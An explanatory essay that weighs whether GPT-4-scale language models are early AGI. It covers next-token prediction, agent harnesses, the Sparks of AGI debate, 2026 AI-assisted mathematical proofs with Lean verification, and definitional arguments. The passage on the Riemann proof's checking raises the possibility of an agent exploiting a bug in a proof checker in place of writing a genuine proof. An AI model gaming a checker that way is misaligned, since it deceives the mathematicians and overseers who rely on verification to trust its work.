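# Are GPT-4-scale language models early AGI, and can agents trained on diverse data get there?

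## What proponents claim, and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to understand, learn and act across a wide range of tasks about as well as a person. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be and how well the system must perform. For decades AGI was a distant aim, and working systems each did one thing, such as playing chess or Go. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model that could write programs, answer bar examination questions and explain why a photograph was funny. Some researchers concluded that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete AGI, and that agents built on similar models could become more complete ones. Others thought this line of work could not lead to general intelligence.

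### How a language model works

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are mostly chunks of words but also include punctuation and markers for where a text starts and ends. A large language model (LLM) in the strict sense, as Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Confusingly, people also use the name for larger systems that contain such a function, such as ChatGPT.

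*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) traces next-token prediction back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who approximated English by hand. To choose each next word, he opened a book at a random page, read until he found the last word he had written, and copied down the word that followed it.

An LLM does the same job with far more context. Take the unfinished sentence "The first person to walk on the Moon was", an example from Shanahan's earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). The model might give the token "Neil" a probability of 0.9 and share the rest among thousands of others. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, and this time "Armstrong" gets nearly all the probability. Long answers come about in the same way, one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of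 the steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to real text. The loss for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Neil", the loss is about 0.1 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, to reduce the loss.

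How much to read into this is disputed. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a person who types the Moon sentence is, in an important sense, asking only which words are likely to follow it in human text. Two years later he complained that readers had taken him for a reductionist. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now preferred "cast as". The correction matters because the training task determines what the model is rewarded for, but not what the network has to compute to do well at it.

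### Pretraining, post-training and learning from the prompt

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the prediction task over a huge and varied collection of text, and often images and audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is awkward to use as an assistant.

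Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the code runs.

GPT-4's broad abilities came mostly from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) finds that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. This is some early support for the idea that broad data produce broad ability, but it is limited. OpenAI published neither the model's size nor the make-up of its data, so outsiders could not check how diverse the data were, and "GPT-4-scale" can only mean roughly GPT-4's training size and ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes gains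 since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

A trained model can also pick up a task from the prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model will continue with the French for the fourth. OpenAI relied on this when it tested GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and put five solved examples before each question. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience".

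### From model to agent

A bare LLM produces text and stops. In an LLM-based agent, the model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act is called the harness, or sometimes "scaffolding".

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness puts the request into a prompt, along with general instructions and a list of available tools, and runs the model. The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here it first requests a command that displays the README. The harness executes the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model has edited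 the file, which is the real product, and outputs a final message telling the user that the diagram is in place.

The model inside this loop still predicts tokens, and its weights don't change. The prompt holds all the information the agent gathers about the user's files, so agents depend heavily on in-context learning. The prompt also keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When a session gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

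The survey *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024) breaks an LLM-based agent into five parts: the model, an objective, a memory, a set of actions, and a step called "rethink", in which the agent reviews the result of its last action. It presents the four parts added to the model as partial remedies for known weaknesses of LLMs used alone. A bare model tends to neglect material in the middle of a long prompt, its knowledge goes out of date between training runs, and it cannot operate a calculator or run code by itself.

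### The argument as it stood in 2023

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey by a group at Fudan University, defines AGI by its breadth. An AGI system could acquire knowledge and apply it in many different fields, as people do, while narrow AI handles a single task such as Go. The survey reports that proponents believe models like GPT-4 can serve as early versions of AGI systems because of the breadth and depth of GPT-4's capabilities, which a Microsoft team had documented that spring. Proponents also hold that agents built on such models could bring more advanced versions.

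Proponents' main argument is that LLM-based agents can develop AGI capabilities if developers can train them on a large and diverse enough set of data that are "projections of the real world" and contain a rich array of tasks.

*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) calls text a projection of the world, a distillation of what people have observed and reasoned. A shadow is also a projection. It loses the object's depth, but shadows cast from many angles narrow down what the object's shape can be. Similarly, a cookery book, a repair manual and a physics lecture each record something different about how heat behaves, and a network that predicts all three well has to be consistent with all of them. On this account, diversity matters separately from quantity, because more text of the same kind would add little, like more shadows from the same angle.

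Learning to predict text involves learning to perform tasks, because ordinary text contains many examples of them. Accurately predicting the English translation that follows a French sentence amounts to translating, and predicting the code that follows a description of a function amounts to programming. Nobody has to label these passages as exercises. Xi and colleagues also report the argument that predicting text forces a model to compress it, and that understanding and reasoning emerge from this compression.

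This argument has two weaknesses. Even if data contain traces of the world, training may not extract them, because a network might lower its loss by more superficial means. The condition "sufficiently large and diverse" also has no numerical threshold, so a proponent can always blame a failure on too little data.

Xi and colleagues report that opponents object that a system relying on next-token prediction merely reacts to its input and does not simulate human thought. Opponents also object that LLMs make foolish mistakes because they do not learn how the world works by observing or experiencing it. On this view, AGI needs a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including after its own actions. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and the best-known advocate of this approach, as calling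 LLMs "an off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) develop the complaint about experience more fully in *Brain in a Vat*. They argue that knowledge requires repeated trial and error as well as passive input, and that handling real objects gives a stronger signal for forming concepts than reading about them. In their account, a generally intelligent agent also generates new tasks for itself, guided by its own values, which is something no amount of text directly supplies.

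The complaint that these models merely react has held up less well. Developers now train "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and gave reasons for it, while a reasoning model considered and rejected a pencil and a candle before answering "coffee bean". "Merely reactive" is no longer a good description of what these systems do, though opponents can still say that nothing fundamental has changed, because the systems produce the steps one token at a time.

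Experience is harder to judge because reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is a kind of trial and error. Proponents can count it as more diverse data, and opponents can take it as a concession that passive data were not enough. Both readings have some merit, so anyone citing evidence from recent models has to specify which kind of training produced the ability.

### Three claims

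Proponents conflate three claims, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for all three. The status claim is that GPT-4-scale models are already early versions of AGI. The data claim is that training on large, diverse data reflecting the real world is enough to produce general capabilities. The agent claim is that agents built on such models can become more advanced versions of AGI.

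Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Only the status claim would hold if GPT-4 met a modest standard for generality, but more data brought little further gain and agents built on such models failed at long tasks. The data claim alone would hold if GPT-4 fell short, but a later model with a new design, trained on far wider data, became general without any harness. The agent claim could also be true alone, and *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* comes close to that position, arguing that LLMs are not AGI but are a foundation on which a larger system with other components could reach it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, also hold a mixed view. They credit the success of LLMs mainly to very large networks and diverse data, yet call the resulting abilities "superficial and brittle" and want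 embodiment, causal reasoning and better memory before they would speak of human-level intelligence.

Xi and colleagues were too cautious in thinking that nobody could say which side was right until true AGI arrived. At least parts of the dispute can already be checked against the record of newer models, which have long surpassed GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school pupils. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

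The status claim is hard to refute, first because its threshold is low. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) applies a published scale to ChatGPT and its contemporaries. On that scale, a system counts as "emerging AGI" if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) starts its own scale with an "embryonic" level. With thresholds this low, an isolated weakness does not refute the claim. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar examination but in the bottom twentieth on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Proponents see this gap as a sign that its generality is incomplete, while opponents see it as a sign that it has none. Evidence that GPT-4's breadth was illusory would count more strongly against the claim. For example,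 its scores could be inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. OpenAI found a minority of the examination problems in the training data and reported the lower of GPT-4's scores with and without them. The status claim would be seriously weakened if GPT-4's results collapsed on new questions across many subjects. "Early version" also suggests a forerunner, and in that sense it would count against the claim if later, more general systems turned out to work in quite different ways.

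Testing the data claim requires experiments that change the data and keep nearly everything else the same. Researchers could train models of equal size on equal amounts of more and less varied material, then test them on problems unlike anything in either set. Success on such problems is called out-of-distribution generalisation. The claim would be much weaker if variety helped only on problems resembling the training data. It would also be weaker if models kept needing far more examples than people do. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) emphasises this point, and reports the argument that LLMs store a huge collection of special cases, whereas people form compact abstractions. Needing more examples would not quite refute the claim, which requires only enough data, not efficient learning, but it would mean that enough data may not exist for rare skills.

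When an agent succeeds, it can be hard to tell whether the credit belongs to the model, the harness, or the engineers who fitted the harness to the task. The claim that agents trained on diverse data can reach AGI would be weakened most if the underlying models kept improving but the tasks agents could finish no longer grew in length or variety. It would be weakened almost as much if every new kind of environment needed its own training and hand-built harness, because that would produce a collection of specialists.

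## Hands-on trials of GPT-4, and what later models did with unsolved problems

The claim that GPT-4 is an early form of AGI goes back to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), a study by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. The study is best read as a collection of case reports. A medical case report describes one patient in detail, without a comparison group, and the study describes what GPT-4 did on a series of tasks in much the same way.

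### What the Microsoft team tried

According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?*, the team had six months of access to an unrestricted version of GPT-4, before OpenAI fine-tuned the model for public release. Outsiders therefore could not rerun the trials on the same version. The team made its observations while working to connect GPT-4 to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, from mathematics, programming, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields. Their definition of intelligence covered reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complicated ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They defined an AGI as a system that shows these abilities broadly. GPT-4 did not meet that definition because, according to OpenAI, it did not learn from experience.

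Some of the trials tested whether GPT-4 could use tools with very little instruction. When asked to arrange a dinner with three people on an evening when everyone was free, it looked up the user's calendar, emailed the guests, booked the table and sent the user the details. Other trials combined demands that rarely occur together. GPT-4 wrote JavaScript code that drew a picture in the style of the painter Kandinsky, and the team compared its attempt with ChatGPT's. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, include a request for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is in many textbooks, so the new challenge was to write it in rhyme.

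The team also found that GPT-4 hallucinated, stating invented facts as if they were true, and struggled with some mathematics. The researchers conceded that it could not yet plan complex tasks, and they doubted whether next-word prediction was enough. They still concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. As AIwire points out, Microsoft had a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI and stood to gain from that conclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a similar interest but rejected the conclusion, saying in the same month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

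AIwire reports that GPT-4 passed several mock job interviews on LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. By OpenAI's own counts, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. These results can both be true, but the interviews alone would suggest a much better programmer.

Bubeck's team also reported that GPT-4 could solve a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ma and colleagues object that the team had simplified the problem a great deal, and they gave GPT-4 the original, from 2022. It asks for every function f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, such that for each x exactly one y satisfies

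xf(y) + yf(x) ≤ 2.

GPT-4 gave the right answer, f(x) = 1/x, and would have passed a check of the final answer alone, but its argument was invalid. It assumed that f is continuous, which the problem does not state. It then swapped the order of two terms in an equation and concluded from this that y must equal x. That step has a short proof. If the partner of x were some different y, then x could not be its own partner, so f(x) > 1/x, and for the same reason f(y) > 1/y. But then xf(y) + yf(x) > x/y + y/x ≥ 2, which contradicts the condition.

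### Marcus's reply, and the weaknesses of any case report

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has criticised LLMs for years, replied within a day or so in *The Sparks of AGI?*. He called the claim silly because it was open to any interpretation, and asked whether a calculator, Siri or the early chatbot Eliza could also be an early, incomplete AGI. The comparison goes too far, because a calculator does one thing and the team based its case on GPT-4's breadth. But the team didn't say how broad or skilled GPT-4 had to be to qualify, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the claim. This is a flaw in the team's conclusion, but not necessarily in case reports with definite outcomes.

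Marcus thought the secrecy was more serious. Without access to the training data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 had worked out an answer or seen it before. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had pointed out to him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data, so even a new question could stop being a fair test once somebody had asked it. In another post, Marcus wrote that without the information OpenAI was withholding, nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures.

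The objection applies to every test of a model whose training data is secret, benchmarks included, but it is more serious for a case report. A benchmark with a thousand questions can still be useful if fifty are contaminated, but a case report about a single striking problem provides no evidence of ability if the answer was in the training data.

Even full disclosure would not remove selection bias. Someone chooses which trials to write up, and readers rarely learn how many others went badly. Critics' examples have the same problem. Ma and colleagues set up a conversation between two GPT-4 sessions, starting with the remark "It is hot today", and found that it soon consisted of little but mutual thanks. They took this as a sign that the model's words have no connection to real things, but it could just as well be a result of OpenAI training the model to be polite.

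Reports of failure also go out of date. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that Marcus published a set of easy problems in 2020 that GPT-2 got wrong, and that GPT-3 solved most of them two years later. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those within about a year. A failure applies only to one model on one date, prompted in one way, while a genuine success is lasting evidence that a system of that kind can do the task at least once, though not of how often or why.

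Contamination is the only weakness that the choice of task can largely remove. If nobody knows the answer to a problem, it can't have been in the training data. GPT-4 solved no such problems in the Microsoft trials, but later models did in 2026.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots: a row has 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid has 12. Erdős used a suitably scaled square grid to get n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent, c/log log n, approaches zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the extra term above a fixed positive number.

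In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged in the plane so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs are exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or given a harness for searching through proof strategies. Staff had run it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

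The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. If a whole number m is a sum of two squares in many ways, the grid contains many steps of length √m, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns them into unit steps. The model replaced these numbers with algebraic number systems of higher and higher degree. Each number in such a system has several complex coordinates, so the numbers form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. Keeping only one coordinate flattens a bounded piece of that lattice onto the plane, and the systems are chosen so that steps of length one keep that length.

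Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof. They show that the flattened piece has at most A^f points and at least ½B^f unit pairs, where A and B stay fixed while f grows. With the right number systems B is larger than A, and it follows that

unit pairs ≥ ½ × (number of points)^(log B / log A).

The disproof requires an exponent above 1, and the nine authors' explicit example gives about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, later raised the exponent to 1.014.

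People chose the problem and later used Codex to improve the exposition. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot. The nine mathematicians checked the proof and simplified it, for instance by using a single prime where the model had used many. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Marcus prefers to call the result "AI-assisted", but the blog itself calls it "AI-generated". The blog's label is accurate for the argument itself, since the human work came before and after the model produced it.

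Computers have since checked most of the proof too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. The paper reports a 14,831-line translation of this proof, which assumes only two theorems from earlier literature without proving them. An independent translation by another system, Aleph Prover, is about 33,000 lines long and assumes the same two theorems.

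The selection problem remains. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the result does not show all the times when an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with varying amounts of computation, which is more than most case reports offer, but that does not show how the model did on the rest of the collection. Erdős problems may also suit AI unusually well. Erdős posed thousands of them, and before the autumn, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* observed that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from them.

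### The Jacobian conjecture and quantum Yang–Mills theory

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns the determinant of a polynomial map, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. It held that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. Computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place is enough to check a counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

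In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof establishes that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. That earlier work was people's main contribution to the result.

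### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by supposing that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this assumption by at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

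On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge explained that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Human guidance mattered much more here than in May. In the statement that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, Alpöge says he set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example starts from a long-known proof by Stepanov of a version of the hypothesis for function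 fields, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The proof uses functions that vanish several times over at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to consider imitating this repeated vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X.

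Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but concluded that current AI could not have done it alone. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one successful collaboration what Claude would have done with a weaker guide or none. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with a batch of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

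The checking was unusually thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions the proof had to meet. First, the formal statement had to be the right one. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Second, the code had to compile, and dozens of people compiled it with the same result. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement, which two independent programs confirmed. Fourth, the proof could not exploit a bug in Lean, so volunteers ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false argument.

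The last condition was a real concern. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the two verified checkers, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such software during 2026. Some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug rather than write a real proof, though he had not seen one try without being asked to. Aaronson noted on the day of the announcement that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. A rival 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the same day, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

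In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that this one does not. Mathematicians have good reason to want more than confirmation that a proof is correct. But the checks are decisive on the separate question of whether Claude and Alpöge found a valid argument.

### Do models only recombine what they have read?

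Aaronson used "stochastic parrots" ironically in his title. The phrase comes from a dismissive term coined in 2021, which suggests that LLMs stitch together pieces of text they have seen. If this means that they retrieve stored answers or echo received opinion, the unit distance result refutes it. The literature contained no disproof, and most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so a model that echoed them would have tried to prove it. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, noticed that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into searching for a counterexample. His observation is slightly weaker evidence than the proof, because outsiders saw only an edited version of the reasoning.

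The counterexample does count as recombination if the word means putting known tools to a new use. Alon and colleagues trace its main ingredients to earlier papers in number theory, some of which the model's write-up did not cite. Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to lead OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample in about the same time if somebody had asked them to look for one.

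Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, proposes treating this as a matter of degree. He imagines giving experts the shortest coded string of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the string has k bits and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because experts without the hints could try all 2^k possible strings. The hints for the unit distance problem seem short: look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and let the degree of the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Gowers guesses that a celebrated human proof about a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need much longer hints. Yet he would have recommended the model's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, without hesitation. Much good human mathematics also recombines known tools, so on this reading the objection no longer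 separates models from mathematicians.

The Riemann proof is a harder test. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao's view from March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Marcus objects that no new techniques or concepts have emerged from the proof so far, but nobody has yet understood the argument well enough to say whether it contains any. The credit is also hard to divide by Gowers's measure, because Alpöge supplied part of the string of hints and nobody knows how much that shortened the rest of the search.

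### Which claim the results support

None of these systems was GPT-4. The model behind the unit distance proof came more than three years later, after developers had changed their training methods to include much more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 2026 results therefore cannot show that GPT-4 was already an AGI. If anything, they show how far it was behind later models, since the public GPT-4 could not write a valid proof for an olympiad problem meant for school pupils. Because the later systems are still language models, the results support calling GPT-4 an "early version" of AGI, but only in the weak sense that it was a forerunner.

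The later models' results on unsolved problems bear more directly on the agent claim, though the two best cases support different parts of it. A model without a special harness produced the unit distance proof, which shows that the model at the centre of an agent had become much stronger. In the Riemann proof, such a model sustained a huge piece of work and outside software checked it, but an expert chose the direction.

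Both cases come from mathematics, and Marcus compares the Riemann result to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov did not generalise to much else. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI trained its model for general reasoning, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Marcus's point about Lean and Mathlib is stronger. Mathlib holds over two million lines of mathematics that people formalised over several years, and doctors and managers have no equivalent program to confirm that a long chain of reasoning is correct. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

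These results give the least support to the claim that training agents on diverse data can lead to AGI. Each company used undisclosed training data and combined several kinds of training, so we can't tell from a success whether the variety of the data, the reinforcement learning or the amount of computation made the difference.

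## Arguments from the meaning of general intelligence

Bubeck's team called GPT-4 an early AGI without saying how broad or skilled a system has to be to qualify. Two later essays argue from the meaning of "general intelligence" that language models already have it. The definition also matters financially, because Microsoft has first use of OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reaches AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that since October 2025 an expert panel has to verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI.

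### The 2023 argument: generality is already here

A Google vice president and a Stanford computer scientist published the earlier essay in October 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, discuss the chatbots of that year, including ChatGPT. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow system performs only the tasks its engineers chose and trained it for, while a general system also performs tasks they never envisioned.
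2. Current language models are general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the modalities they handle (such as text, images and sound), the languages they use, and their "instructability", meaning that a user can give them a new task in the prompt.
3. Flaws such as invented citations and arithmetic mistakes do not cancel this generality, because a system without any flaws would be a superintelligence.
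4. These models therefore already have the most important parts of AGI, and people will later recognise them as its first true examples.

Instructability matters most to this argument because in-context learning extends a model's range to any task a user can describe. A model could cover many topics and languages simply because its training data did. The essay gives the example of "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. A model that answers "give" and "take" has followed a definition it probably never saw in training.

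Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare GPT-4-scale models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. Unlike the earlier Differential Analyzer, ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them based on a condition. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but these abilities already made ENIAC general-purpose.

The comparison between general intelligence and general-purpose computation is weaker than it looks, because only computation has an exact definition. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran points out that Alan Turing had a clear idea of a universal computing machine, one that can do whatever any other such machine can do, but may not have applied the same idea to intelligence. An engineer can tell whether a computer is general-purpose by checking its design for loops and conditions, but nobody has a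 similar list of parts for general intelligence, so we can only test models on a sample of tasks.

The essay also divides criticisms into two kinds. A prescriptive criticism is that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, for example with explicit symbols and rules, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this, arguing that if a test lets the wrong systems through, we should improve the test. An empirical criticism is a prediction that systems built in a certain way will fail at something, which is refuted if such a system passes a well-constructed test. Marcus's lists of problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong were empirical criticisms, and newer models solved most of those problems. But this kind of refutation depends heavily on how well the test is constructed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that developers often tune models to the questions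 on an exam, and that passing the bar exam does not qualify a model to practise law.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and Ernie Davis (2023) object that generality alone doesn't make something AGI. Graphics chips were designed for video games but are also useful for training neural networks, and nobody calls them AGI. This objection misses the point about instructability, since a graphics chip can't take on a new task from a description in English. Their objection about competence is better. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that models perform "competently" at almost any task that people can pose in language and score, but the models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can reply that people make mistakes too, but they don't say how many failures a system may have before it stops being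 competent. According to Marcus and Davis, Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also thought that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had lowered the standard for AGI.

The essay's argument is also hard to limit to GPT-4's generation. The essay describes general intelligence as continuous, with bigger models improving gradually, but it also describes a real break between narrow and general systems. These claims are compatible if the break is in the range of tasks a system can do and the gradual improvement is in how well it does them. But then GPT-3, which could also pick up tasks from a prompt, was already a general system in 2020, and "early AGI" describes models of very different quality.

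### The 2026 argument: the standard we use for people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, take people as their yardstick. They work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, sets out their case, which comes to this:

1. General intelligence means enough breadth, or ability in many domains, and enough depth, or strong performance within them. Clear cases show what is enough: people have it and pocket calculators don't.
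2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every kind of task, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models show enough breadth and depth by this standard.
5. They are therefore generally intelligent.

Support for the fourth step comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve.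 Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two.

GPT-4 could hold a conversation, but its results in contest mathematics and competitive programming were far below expert level. The Comment's argument therefore covers GPT-4 only if the first tier is enough. The second tier can't be necessary, since most generally intelligent people will never win an olympiad medal. But adequate conversation is weak evidence by itself, because people are easy to fool. GPT-4 falls somewhere between the two tiers, and the argument doesn't settle whether it counts as generally intelligent.

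Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics object that models have no body, and they reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They argue that a system can be intelligent without goals of its own, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly whenever somebody asks but never takes any initiative. They also argue that needing a huge amount of data doesn't make models less intelligent, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

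Not all of these replies work. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that the Comment starts by defining AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, but later dismisses the demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. If people are the standard, some human abilities can't be excluded just because they are human. The chess example covers only how a skill was acquired. A slow learner at chess can learn a new game tomorrow and still know it next month, whereas GPT-4 kept nothing from a conversation once it was out of the prompt.

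### Novelty, mechanism and look-up tables

Replying to the Comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on benchmarks is a weaker standard. They add that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes, so a machine that answers as a person would may not have a person's abilities.

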